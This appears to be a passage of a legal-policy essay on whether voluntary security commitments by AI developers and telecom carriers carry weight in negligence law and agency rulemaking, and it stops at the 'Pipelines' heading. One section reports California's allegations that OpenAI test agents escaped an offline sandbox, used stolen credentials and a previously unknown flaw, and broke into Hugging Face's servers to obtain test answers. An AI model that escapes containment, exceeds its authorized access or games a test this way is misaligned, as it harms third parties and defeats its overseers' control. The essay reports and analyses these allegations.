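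No statute required coastwise tugs to carry a radio, so the trial judge in *The T.J. Hooper*, Coxe (1931), relied on custom. One captain had testified that 90% of these tugs had radios. Coxe concluded that their use was almost universal and that the owner therefore had a duty to supply working sets. He also had unusually good evidence of causation. Four other tugs with three loaded barges had left Virginia the same afternoon and put in at the breakwater. Three of their captains testified, and Coxe was satisfied that radio reports had persuaded them to go in. The *Montrose*'s captain admitted that he "certainly would have gone" in too if he had heard the reports. The *Hooper*'s captain answered "quite likely", then tried to qualify it.

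The tug owner appealed and lost. Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, agreed that the barges had also been unfit for the voyage, and upheld an order splitting their loss between the barge owner and the tug owner. But he did not accept that there was a custom of supplying radios. He wrote that only one towing company supplied them to its tugs, and the others relied on their crews, if on anything. He held the tug owner liable anyway, because a radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection. In the passage that made the case famous, reproduced in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that "Courts must in the end say what is required."

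The two opinions suggest two ways to use an AI commitment. Under Coxe's approach, a plaintiff would show that nearly every leading developer takes a precaution, such as hiring an outside auditor, and that the defendant did not. Under Hand's, it might be enough that a few developers take the precaution, if it is inexpensive and clearly works. Where only part of an industry had adopted a useful device, Hand was willing to call the others "too slack". A plaintiff could then cite one careful developer's practice against its rivals, although few AI safeguards are as well proven as radio was in 1928.

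Both judges looked at what tug owners did, though, while a commitment records what companies intend to do. Six developers have promised to hire auditors, but if four of them never do, the promise is not a custom. The Joint Commitment could therefore become a custom, as Cato suggests, only if the signatories keep it.

Courts usually give custom more weight in medical malpractice than in other negligence cases, letting doctors' own accepted practice largely set the standard of care. AI developers have no licensing system or long record of settled practice to justify the same treatment, though they might want it because outsiders find their work hard to judge.

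### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Hand later gave a more explicit test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). An owner is negligent if it skips a precaution when B is less than P × L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

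Suppose the cloud company would have to spend an extra $400,000 a year to patch critical flaws in 14 days instead of 45. A break-in would cost its customers $30 million, and faster patching would lower the annual chance of one from 3% to 1%. Faster patching would therefore prevent an expected $600,000 in losses a year (2% of $30 million), which is more than it costs, so failing to do it is negligent. If a break-in would cost customers only $12 million, the benefit drops to $240,000 a year and the company can reasonably keep its 45-day schedule.

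The company's 14-day promise helps to prove these numbers but does not change them. A company that told customers it patched within 14 days will struggle to persuade a jury that it could not afford to.

The calculation is much harder for frontier AI. Suppose a stolen model could cause $20 billion of damage, and better protection of its weights would cost $5 million a year. If the protection lowers the annual chance of such a disaster by one in 1,000, it is worth $20 million a year and the developer should pay for it, but if the reduction is only one in 10,000, it is worth $2 million and the developer need not. No one has the data to choose confidently between those estimates. Jurors would probably look for what the developers themselves had thought necessary, and a signed commitment would be an obvious place to start.

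### A company's own rules and an industry's code

Many courts refuse to treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), a customer who slipped on a puddle in a store's garden area offered the company's manuals as evidence against it. The trial judge told jurors that a violation of the manuals tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart recognized as ordinary. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may choose to do more than ordinary care requires without raising the legal standard.

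The main reason courts decline to treat a company's internal rule as the standard of care is fairness to careful companies. If a developer promises to patch its servers in three days and takes five, while a rival promises nothing and takes 50, it would be odd to hold only the first one negligent. Doing so would also encourage companies to write weaker rules. These courts often still let jurors see the rule, because it can show that the company knew about a danger and that a precaution was practical.

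An industry-wide code is better evidence of ordinary care than one company's policy. Competitors who agree on a precaution have presumably found it affordable, and their code is less likely to reflect unusual caution. (It may well reflect too little, which is why Hand would not let an industry set its own test.) On this reasoning, a single developer's safety framework is useful mainly to show what that developer knew and could do. The White House and Seoul commitments are closer to an industry code because rival companies accepted the same text, but some of that text is too general to help a jury.

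The general wording may be deliberate. Crowell & Moring observe that trade associations "often take great care" to stop plaintiffs from using an industry standard against their members. They cite Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety program, which its trade association describes as a "performance improvement initiative" with "flexible management practices". A plaintiff would have trouble proving that a chemical company had violated a flexible practice. The qualifiers in the September 2023 AI commitments and in the phone carriers' October letter offer similar protection.

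### When a promise creates a duty to strangers

So far the commitment has been evidence about a duty that already exists. Under the law of voluntary undertakings, a commitment might create the duty itself. Most American courts draw on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of judge-made law. It applies to someone who undertakes to provide services to another and should recognize that those services are necessary to protect a third person. If he performs them carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, he may be liable in any of three situations:

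- His carelessness increased the risk.
- He had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because someone relied on him.

A typical defendant is a safety inspector. A factory hires him to check its boilers and stops checking them itself. He misses a crack, and the boiler injures a worker. Because the factory relied on the inspection, the worker can sue the inspector even though the two never dealt with each other.

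This rule is hard to apply to a security pledge made to a government. Suppose a developer that signed the Joint Commitment neglects its controls, and its model shuts down a hospital's equipment, injuring a patient. The developer would first argue that it had promised to manage its own systems, not to perform a service for the government. Courts also disagree about whether a promise is enough when the company has not begun to carry it out.

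If the patient got past those arguments, she would still have to fit one of the three situations. Courts generally compare the danger with what it would have been if the company had never undertaken anything, so the pledge itself did not increase the risk. The government does not normally owe a patient a duty to keep hackers out of a hospital, so the developer did not take one over. She would therefore have to show reliance. She probably never heard of the pledge, but the hospital might have connected the developer's model to its systems because of it, and a purchasing memo that mentioned the pledge would greatly help her prove that.

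The government might also have relied on a promise by giving up a rule. The phone carriers' commitments are better evidence of this than anything the AI developers have signed, because the FCC wrote that the commitments showed its ruling was unnecessary. But a subscriber suing over stolen call records would face serious difficulties. The FCC gave a separate legal reason for rescinding the ruling, and its chairman had opposed the ruling from the beginning. Trade associations made the promises on behalf of unnamed carriers, and the subscriber's loss of privacy is not physical harm.

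Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint dated July 1, uses the undertaking rule against an AI executive. Lines, who survived a suicide attempt after long conversations with ChatGPT, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that Altman voluntarily took charge of GPT-4o safety work that OpenAI had assigned to other teams, then cut months of testing to days so that the launch would beat a competitor's by one day. The claim fits section 324A better than a claim based on a pledge would, because it rests on work that Altman allegedly did for OpenAI, which owed its own duty to customers. Lines must still prove his claim, and a win would offer little guidance on promises to a president.

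### The liability of those who write the standards

Courts have also considered whether a trade association can be liable for writing a standard that is too weak. William Snyder had heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984 and later learned he had contracted AIDS from donated blood. The blood bank that supplied it belonged to the American Association of Blood Banks. No direct test for the virus existed at the time, but Snyder argued that the association should have recommended indirect tests to screen out risky donors.

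In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (Pollock, 1996), New Jersey's highest court held that the association owed William Snyder, a patient, a duty of care. The association wrote the standards for nearly every American blood bank, inspected the banks and accredited them. LexPlug's summary of the case, *William v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks*, attributes the duty to this dominant role and to the association's invitation to rely on its standards. The dissent agreed that there was a duty but would have required only good faith, because the association was acting almost as a government regulator. That standard would protect an association that made an honest mistake, even a careless one.

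Three years later the same association won a very similar case in California, *N.N.V. v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks*. A child had developed AIDS after a transfusion in December 1984, and the trial court ruled for the association without a trial. The California Court of Appeal agreed that the association owed the child no duty. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) asked whether an association should face a negligence suit at all when its members adopt its standard "without compulsion". *N.N.V.* may matter more than *Snyder* for AI because several leading developers have their headquarters in California.

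Courts in other states disagree too. In *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber Co* (Wolfson, 1999), an Illinois appeals court held that a trade association owed no duty to construction workers who relied on its instructions for installing roof trusses, though it limited the ruling to the facts of the case. In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith, Inc* (Schultheis, 2000), a Washington State court held that the National Spa and Pool Institute did owe a duty. Even after its own study found that tall, athletic young men risked serious injury, the institute had kept a standard that allowed a certain diving board on certain pools.

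An association's control over its members seems to explain many of the results. Venable (2009), a law firm that reviewed these cases for trade associations, warned that an association's liability may rise when it becomes its industry's rule-maker or exerts control over its members. The telecom associations' October letter described members' practices without inspecting or accrediting anyone, so it has little in common with the blood banks' program. The working group in the Warner-Cruz bill would come closer, because it would write the practices and set up a network of assessors to certify them. This gives associations an unfortunate incentive, because writing a vague letter carries less legal risk than checking whether members are secure.

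### The argument that AI commitments already have legal force

*Catastrophic Liability* relies on *The T.J. Hooper* to treat NIST's AI framework as evidence of reasonable practice. A supplement to that framework suggests that companies plan how to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. In the 2023 White House commitments, the developers agreed to work through forums for sharing standards such as NIST's framework. They have also warned publicly that AI could cause catastrophes, so they can hardly call one unforeseeable. The paper concludes that a developer without a plan to halt would be liable for any damage that followed, and that many developers appeared to be in breach already.

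The paper's argument is sound on evidence. A jury could consider NIST's framework and the White House text together, and a company that had endorsed both would find it awkward to call them unreasonable. But the conclusion about liability goes too far. The plan to halt is a suggested action in NIST's framework, which companies may apply "as best suits their needs", and naming the framework as a forum for sharing standards is not a promise to follow every suggestion in it. *The T.J. Hooper* also supports the argument less than the paper claims. Few owners supplied radios, but Coxe found that most tugs had one on board, so Hand's remark that even universal neglect is no excuse went further than the case required.

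A plaintiff who proved a clear breach would still have to prove the other elements of negligence. Under California's general rule, people owe reasonable care to anyone their own conduct might foreseeably injure. That would probably cover a hospital attacked by a model that the developer was running itself. The duty is much narrower when a developer has only failed to stop someone else from causing harm. If criminals steal a model and use it to attack a water company, the company would normally need a special relationship with the developer to be owed a duty, and a promise to the White House about protecting model weights is unlikely to create one.

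*Catastrophic Liability* proposes holding AI developers responsible for harm caused by third parties if the developers' security was inadequate, as nuclear plant operators already are. Similarly, under ordinary negligence law, a criminal's act does not necessarily relieve a defendant of liability if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A developer that promised in 2023 to guard its weights against insiders and thieves could not easily claim that theft was unforeseeable, even if the promise did not create a duty.

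Causation is a further problem. In *The T.J. Hooper*, two captains admitted or half admitted that a working radio would have sent them into harbor. It is harder to show that a written plan to halt would have prevented harm, because the developer might never have used it or might have judged the dangerous model acceptable. The paper acknowledges that courts already have trouble separating a doctor's mistake from an AI system's in medicine, and predicts more trouble with models that act on their own. It proposes that developers document their decisions thoroughly. Such records would help victims who could get them in a lawsuit, but a developer with something to hide has less reason to write them.

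Negligence law also gives little protection against purely financial loss. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, residents moved away and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover those losses in negligence. If a patient dies during a cyberattack on a hospital, the family has suffered a traditional kind of harm. But a hospital that only pays consultants and cancels appointments may recover nothing, and courts differ on whether destroyed data counts as damaged property. Because most security failures cost money without injuring anyone, this may be the most common reason claims fail.

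### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The largest case so far over a frontier developer's security avoids most of these obstacles because it is not a negligence suit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The agents got out, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, and entered Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California alleges that about 700 agents took part over about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents were apparently after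 the answers to a test, and that they reached five customer datasets.

*The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General's complaint, alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its experimental models that it keeps in its public ones, and that it missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI has maintained that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the larger figure is OpenAI's own count of lost control, not of confirmed attacks.

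California alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without authorization. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of improperly obtained money and any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires California to prove that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular victim, or that the victim's loss was more than financial.

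The state could have added a negligence claim, as Florida did when it sued OpenAI and Altman over harm from ChatGPT. Florida's ten counts include negligence and gross negligence, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

California's opening allegations rely on OpenAI's assurances to users and the public, not on a pledge to a government. They do not mention the White House commitments or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about monitoring its models robustly and testing them in secure environments, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In a negligence case, OpenAI could argue, as Wal-Mart did, that a company's private rules do not set the legal standard. That argument is weaker against a claim of deception, because a broken internal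 policy can show that the company's public statements were untrue.

Questions of reasonable care could still enter through the nuisance claim. According to International Business Times UK, California argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to outsiders outweighs its value to society, an argument much like Hand's comparison of burden and risk. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has called it a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and stronger controls on agents. Those promises may be of limited use to the plaintiff in a negligence suit, because courts generally do not admit repairs made after an accident as proof of fault, to avoid discouraging defendants from making them. The Joint Commitment also came after the attack, so the relevant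 pledges for July 2026 are those of 2023 and 2024.

OpenAI's public response resembles an argument from custom. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and was working with Bonta's office. If every developer has trouble containing its agents, it may be that no one yet knows how to do it, or that the whole industry ran tests it should have postponed. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a failing shared by the whole industry is not a complete defense. As of mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

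## Whether a regulator may accept promises in place of a rule

A court deciding whether an agency may accept a promise in place of a rule looks first at the statute. Suppose cloud storage companies offered to patch within 14 days if an agency agreed not to set a patching deadline. If Congress had ordered the agency to set a deadline, it could not lawfully accept the offer. If Congress had only allowed it to set one, it could accept, though it might have to explain its decision to a court. If Congress had told it to prefer voluntary standards, it might have to accept.

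### When Congress orders an agency to regulate

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 set up a committee of government scientists to pick the chemicals that most needed testing for risks to health or the environment. Once the committee named a chemical, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had twelve months either to begin a rulemaking that would require manufacturers to test it or to publish its reasons for not doing so. EPA fell behind early, and in 1980 a federal court in New York directed it to propose rules for 18 chemicals, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's entry *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Costle* (1980).

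In late 1981 EPA began to offer manufacturers the chance to negotiate a testing program with its scientists. EPA would publish the program for comment and, if satisfied, accept it in place of a rule. It expected to get the data sooner this way. GAO's *EPA Implementation of Selected Aspects of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1982) concluded that EPA could accept such agreements "in appropriate instances".

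The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued with a labor organization over four of the chemicals and won. EPA argued that the statute called for a rule only where testing was "necessary" to produce data, and that this condition was no longer met once companies had agreed to test. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1984), Judge Duffy replied that EPA would not have negotiated the tests unless it thought the data were missing.

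Duffy also listed what the public lost without a rule. Under a test rule, companies faced penalties for violations, EPA had to give prompt public notice of the results, and citizens could sue to enforce the rule. Judges could also review a final rule closely, but it was unclear whether they could review a negotiated program at all. The chemical manufacturers' association answered that other mechanisms "essentially" covered most of this, but Duffy would not let EPA replace Congress's scheme with "haphazard and informal purported equivalents".

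The ruling still let EPA decline to regulate a chemical if it published its reasons, but if EPA decided that companies should do the tests, it had to issue a rule. NRDC did not object to negotiation, and Duffy thought it better than "blind, often impractical, bureaucratic blundering". He ordered the parties to try to agree on a timetable for turning the existing programs into rules. As a middle course, EPA began using enforceable consent agreements in 1986, and Congress wrote such agreements into the statute in 2016.

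Even a direct order from Congress may achieve little. In more than seven years the committee had named 73 chemicals, and EPA had not finished any test rules. Duffy also accepted that EPA could "initiate" a rulemaking with a preliminary notice that only described its plans and asked for comments, so an agency can meet a deadline for starting a rule and still take years to finish it.

NRDC could sue because a provision let "any person" sue EPA for neglecting a duty that was "not discretionary". EPA could choose between a rulemaking and an explanation, but it had to do one or the other. Without such a provision, a court can still use the general law on federal agencies to compel a specific action that a statute requires, as the Supreme Court explained in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004).

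### When Congress leaves the choice to the agency

Many statutes give an agency power to regulate without specifying what it must require. A 1966 statute required the Transportation Department to issue car safety standards but let it choose which devices to require. In 1977 the department ordered carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", meaning airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. It estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, it rescinded the order before the first deadline.

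The department's reason was that carmakers had changed their plans. It had expected them to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but they now intended to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of those belts and leave them that way. The department was no longer confident that the requirement would increase seatbelt use, and did not think it justified the cost of about $1 billion.

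Insurers challenged the rescission, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It normally fails if it:

- relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider
- ignored an important aspect of the problem
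- gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence
- reached a conclusion too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of view.

Judges may not substitute their own policy. They also may not rescue an agency by thinking of better reasons than it gave.

The department's main mistake was never considering an airbag requirement. If detachable belts were the problem, it could have stopped accepting them. All nine justices agreed on this, and White added that it was "not enough that the regulated industry has eschewed a given safety device". By five votes to four, the Court also held that the department had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly. A driver who reattaches an automatic belt is protected on every later trip until someone detaches it again, so the belts might well help people who forget to buckle up. An agency may drop a rule because it seriously doubts that the rule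 will work, but it must use the evidence to explain why.

Suppose the carmakers had instead promised to put airbags in a third of their cars. Under *State Farm*, the department could have cited that promise as a reason to rescind the rule. But it would have needed some reason to expect the companies to keep the promise, and an explanation of why a third of cars was enough.

### When an agency never starts

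The carmakers had argued that judges should treat revoking a rule like refusing to write one, which they believed called for less demanding review. White disagreed because an agency that revokes a rule is reversing its own earlier judgment about how best to carry out the statute. It therefore owes a fuller explanation than an agency that never acted.

Courts review an agency's inaction more leniently than its actions for practical reasons. An agency that has not acted has imposed no burden on anyone and may have compiled no evidence for a judge to examine. It must also choose among many problems with limited staff, and a judge is badly placed to decide that phone network security should come before robocalls. A court can usually review an agency's refusal of a formal petition for a rule, but the Supreme Court called such review "extremely limited" and "highly deferential" in *Massachusetts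 v. EPA* (2007). If nobody has petitioned and no statute sets a deadline, a court usually has no decision to review.

In Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. One of EPA's reasons was that voluntary federal programs already offered an effective response to climate change. The Court rejected that reason because it had nothing to do with the statutory question of whether the gases contribute to pollution that endangers health or welfare. An agency can still cite an industry's promises when its statute makes them relevant, for example by asking whether a rule is necessary.

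### When Congress prefers voluntary standards

The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees products such as toys and household appliances. Under the U.S. Code, it "shall rely upon" a voluntary standard rather than write its own whenever following the standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and "substantial compliance" is likely.

For example, a trade association's standard might call for portable heaters to have a switch that cuts the power when they tip over, to prevent fires. If the switch prevents nearly all these fires and 95% of heaters have it, the Commission probably cannot make it compulsory, even if it would prefer a binding rule. It can issue one if the switch often fails or only half of heaters have it. The statute sets no minimum percentage.

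Another section of the U.S. Code requires the Commission to determine that both conditions hold, and to publish that determination, in order to end a rulemaking in favor of a voluntary standard. The standard must already exist, so an offer to write one later does not count. The Commission must also have procedures for monitoring whether companies comply.

When the Consumer Product Safety Commission relies on a voluntary standard for heaters instead of a rule, the standard gains some legal force. A company that learns its heaters do not meet the standard must report this to the Commission immediately. Under the Commission's regulations, this duty arises only if the Commission ended a rulemaking, or withdrew a rule, after explicitly determining that the standard was adequate and likely to be followed. If it had never addressed heaters, companies would have no duty to report a failure to meet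 the standard.

Congress can also withdraw the preference for voluntary standards. In 2008 it ordered the Consumer Product Safety Commission to turn voluntary standards for cribs, strollers and similar infant products into mandatory ones.

### The FCC's reversal in court

CALEA requires the FCC to write rules implementing section 105, and the agency adopted them in 1999. A challenger could cite *NRDC v. EPA* and argue that those rules are too weak, but CALEA doesn't specifically require a rule on passwords or patching. The FCC probably could choose whether to adopt the wider security rules proposed in January 2025.

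A court would review the withdrawal of those proposed rules only lightly. They had never taken effect, and the FCC noted that without public comments there was "no record" to address. *State Farm* fits the rescission of the declaratory ruling better because that ruling was already in force. GAO found that the rescission removed "immediate" obligations and changed how carriers must assess their compliance. That finding would help a challenger, even though GAO's opinions do not bind courts. The FCC could reply that a ten-month-old ruling, contested from the start, was hardly a settled policy.

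The judges would probably begin with the FCC's legal ground. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to the agency. If the judges agreed with the FCC that the January ruling had misread CALEA, they could uphold the rescission without considering the carriers' promises.

If the courts disagreed, the FCC would have to rely on its separate policy ground, and the carriers' promises would matter. But if section 105 does oblige carriers to secure their networks, the FCC could withdraw its advice on how to comply but could not excuse them from the statute just because they are cooperating.

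On the policy ground, the FCC has one advantage over the Transportation Department. The carriers reported that they had improved their security, which is a more sensible reason to think a rule unnecessary than the carmakers' plans, which had made the Department's rule less useful. But the evidence of improvement came mainly from the trade associations' own letter, although the FCC (2025) said in its press release that providers "have demonstrated a strengthened cybersecurity posture". The FCC also acknowledged in its order that attackers were still exploiting some of the vulnerabilities involved in Salt Typhoon.

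Better evidence may have been available. Senator Cantwell asked the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon in June 2025 for documents proving they had fixed their networks, but neither company supplied them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*. A witness quoted there wanted carriers held to "a verification regime" the month after the FCC's vote. A court might ask why the FCC didn't demand similar documents before it relied on the letter.

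The FCC also did not consider a narrower ruling, such as one limited to carriers' switching premises, an omission similar to the department's failure to consider airbags. But judges give considerable deference to agencies' predictions about which approach will work, and the FCC had other policy reasons, including the ruling's vagueness. The policy ground might well be upheld, but more because of those reasons than because of the promises.

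A carrier can also get into court much more easily than a customer can. Communications Daily's *Texas Groups Ask 5th Circuit to Overrule FCC's Salt Typhoon Ruling* (2025) reports that two associations, one for businesses and one for cable companies, challenged the January ruling in a federal appeals court that June. They objected that the FCC had found a universal security mandate in "a single sentence" of a 1994 statute. Their lead lawyer, Thomas Johnson of Wiley Rein, was also one of the two lawyers who sent the October letter offering the industry's commitments as an alternative to the ruling.

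Anyone suing to restore the ruling would first have to show a concrete injury that a court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers, journalists and others who feared that the government would intercept their calls could not sue, because the harm was too speculative. A person whose calls Salt Typhoon recorded would have a better case, but would still have to show a real risk of further harm that the ruling would reduce. EPIC took part in the FCC's proceeding, but it would also have to show harm to itself or its members.

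A challenger also has only 60 days to ask an appeals court to review an FCC order of this kind, so the period ended in early 2026. Anyone who missed it could petition the FCC for a new rule and sue if it refused, but the court would then apply the more deferential test for agency inaction.

### Frontier AI

No federal statute orders an agency to write a security rule for frontier AI developers, so a group like NRDC cannot sue to enforce such a duty. There is also no rule whose repeal an agency would have to justify. When President Trump accepted the Joint Commitment, he therefore gave up nothing that a court could restore. The Supreme Court also held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on judicial review.

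Someone could petition for a rule from an agency that already has relevant powers. The FTC, for instance, might be able to declare careless protection of model weights an unfair practice, but it can propose such a rule only if it has reason to believe the practice is prevalent. If the FTC denied the petition and cited the developers' 2023 promises to protect their weights, those promises would be relevant to prevalence, provided the companies were keeping them. A court would probably uphold the denial.

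A new statute could change this, depending on its wording. If Congress required an agency to adopt a rule on protecting model weights within 18 months, the agency could not accept the 2023 promises instead. It could still negotiate with developers and copy the best of their terms into the rule, much as Duffy told EPA to do. A deadline for finishing the rule would be more useful than a deadline for starting it, and giving outsiders a right to sue would make either deadline easier to enforce. If Congress only allowed the agency to adopt a rule, developers' promises could keep the agency from ever starting one, and courts would seldom interfere.

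Congress might instead copy the consumer product statute. Developers would then have a strong reason to present the Joint Commitment as the voluntary standard that the agency must accept. The Commitment would probably fail in its present form. It does not define "robust" controls or mention model weights, so an agency could hardly determine that it adequately reduces a risk. A detailed technical standard would have a better chance.

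"Substantial compliance" is also a poor test for frontier AI. If the makers of 5% of heaters ignore a standard, roughly 5% of heaters lack the switch. But if five of six leading developers guard their models well and the sixth does not, a thief can steal the sixth's model and may do nearly as much damage with it as with any of the others.

### A later regulator's freedom to change course

An agency's decision to accept a promise does not bind its later leaders. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspended an earlier passive restraint requirement because he expected the public to resist it, and proposed a demonstration project with up to 500,000 cars. Within months of taking office, his successor, Brock Adams, decided that the project was unnecessary and made passive restraints mandatory. In his partial dissent in *State Farm*, Justice William Rehnquist called a change of administration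 "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reappraising regulations. Regulated companies can ask an agency's new leaders to consider what the companies spent in reliance on the old policy, but courts almost never hold the government to an informal understanding.

The carriers' commitments would therefore not stop a later FCC from writing security rules. The FCC's narrow reading of section 105, its legal ground for the 2025 rescission, could be a bigger obstacle. If a court adopted that reading, a later FCC would have to base its rules on another statute or wait for Congress to act.

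Congress can also limit an agency by disapproving a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which bars the agency from reissuing it in "substantially the same form" without new legislation. If Congress disapproved the 2025 rescission, the FCC could not reissue it unchanged. A federal appeals court has read this ban narrowly in a case about the FCC's data breach rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Court Finds FCC Data Breach Rules Not Blocked by Congressional Review Act*, though one of the three judges dissented on the main issues. Under that reading, the FCC might still be able to drop part of the January ruling.

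A regulator that tries promises first keeps the power to regulate later, but it may lose years because regulation is slow. The Transportation Department first proposed passive restraints in 1969 and had issued about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject by the time of *State Farm*. After losing that case, it adopted a new requirement with a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief.

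The promises can still save a later regulator some work. Carriers that reported faster patching in 2025 could not easily tell the FCC in 2029 that faster patching is impossible. Duffy thought it should be "a straightforward task" to turn EPA's negotiated programs into rules, because the programs already contained test standards and deadlines. The carriers' letter would be harder to convert, since the FCC would still have to decide how quickly carriers must patch.

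## What happened to earlier voluntary security and resilience programs

The carriers' letter of October 2025 had a precedent in 2016, when phone companies offered the FCC a set of promises about disasters and the agency dropped a proposed rule. Critics argue that such bargains forestall regulation. Ropes & Gray's phrase about the June 2026 order, "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow", expresses the opposite view, that a voluntary program is an early version of a rule. The history of five American programs gives some support to both views. Several lasted for years while regulators refrained from imposing rules, and the rules that eventually came often reused what companies had already agreed to do.

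### Wireless networks in disasters

Superstorm Sandy knocked out a quarter of the wireless towers in the affected areas of the East Coast in October 2012, an FCC commissioner later recalled. In 2013 the agency proposed that every carrier report daily, during a major emergency, the share of its cell sites still working. Customers could then compare carriers, and a carrier with a poor record would have a reason to strengthen its network. The carriers objected that the figure would mislead people, because a phone may still connect through a small antenna nearby when a large tower is down. They also expected the reports to take staff away from repairs.

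In April 2016, AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile, U.S. Cellular, Verizon and their trade association, CTIA, offered the Wireless Network Resiliency Cooperative Framework instead. They promised to let other carriers' customers roam onto their networks during disasters where technically feasible, share equipment, plan with local officials and help consumers prepare. They also agreed to let the FCC publish outage figures, but only as totals for all carriers in a county. Customers could learn what share of local cell sites were down but not how many were their own carrier's, so they could not compare carriers as the FCC had wanted.

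That December, the FCC accepted the framework and closed the proceeding in *Improving the Resiliency of Mobile Wireless Communications Networks* (2016). New York City had told the FCC that it "remains unconvinced" that competing companies had enough reason to follow their own program. The city also thought the conditions were too strict, since the promises applied only when federal officials had activated both a team that supports the restoration of communications and the FCC's outage reporting system. Officials never activated the support team during the Louisiana floods of August 2016, but several carriers told FCC staff that they had honored their roaming and aid arrangements anyway.

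It was hard to know how well the framework worked overall. GAO advised the FCC to develop performance measures with the industry and monitor the results. In November 2018, FCC chairman Ajit Pai began a "comprehensive review" and asked carriers how they had used the framework, as Hill reported in *FCC asks industry to report on network resiliency* (2018).

After Hurricane Ida, severe winter storms in Texas and more wildfires in the West, the FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2022) made most of the framework compulsory for every company that runs its own mobile network. It also loosened the conditions, which wildfires and power shutoffs in California had not met. Either of the two federal activations is now enough, and a state can ask the FCC to apply the rule. Carriers must now test roaming with their neighbors and, if the FCC asks after a disaster, report on how their arrangements worked.

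The carriers' promises made this rule easier to write and defend. The FCC copied the carriers' roaming conditions almost word for word. When AT&T and others warned that a mandate would remove flexibility, the agency could answer that the industry had written the flexible wording itself. It expected the framework's signatories to spend little because they already did most of what the rule required. It estimated that setup would cost the 63 smaller carriers outside the framework about $945,000 in total, or $15,000 each. No commenter disputed the FCC's authority.

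The rule keeps the 2016 framework as a safe harbor. If a carrier files a declaration that it follows the framework, the FCC presumes that it complies with several of the rule's provisions, though not those on roaming. Misleading the FCC with a false declaration is much easier to punish than breaking a voluntary promise.

But the carriers also gained a lasting benefit. The 2022 rule does not require them to publish outage figures by company, and the FCC still releases its disaster data without naming providers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025). The framework delayed regulation for several years, and the carriers had largely drafted the rule that followed. After two of their trade associations petitioned the FCC, its *Resilient Networks* (2023) extended the compliance deadline to May 1, 2024.

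The disaster rule was still in force in 2026. The FCC had adopted it because an earlier set of promises did not reach far enough, and had used it for Hurricane Helene in September 2024, at Florida's request. The FCC's *Delete Delete Delete* (2026) records that on November 20, 2025, the agency voted to remove the rule's expired deadline and left its duties unchanged. On the same day, the FCC rescinded its ruling on carriers' security duties and accepted new promises about security.

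### Pipelines

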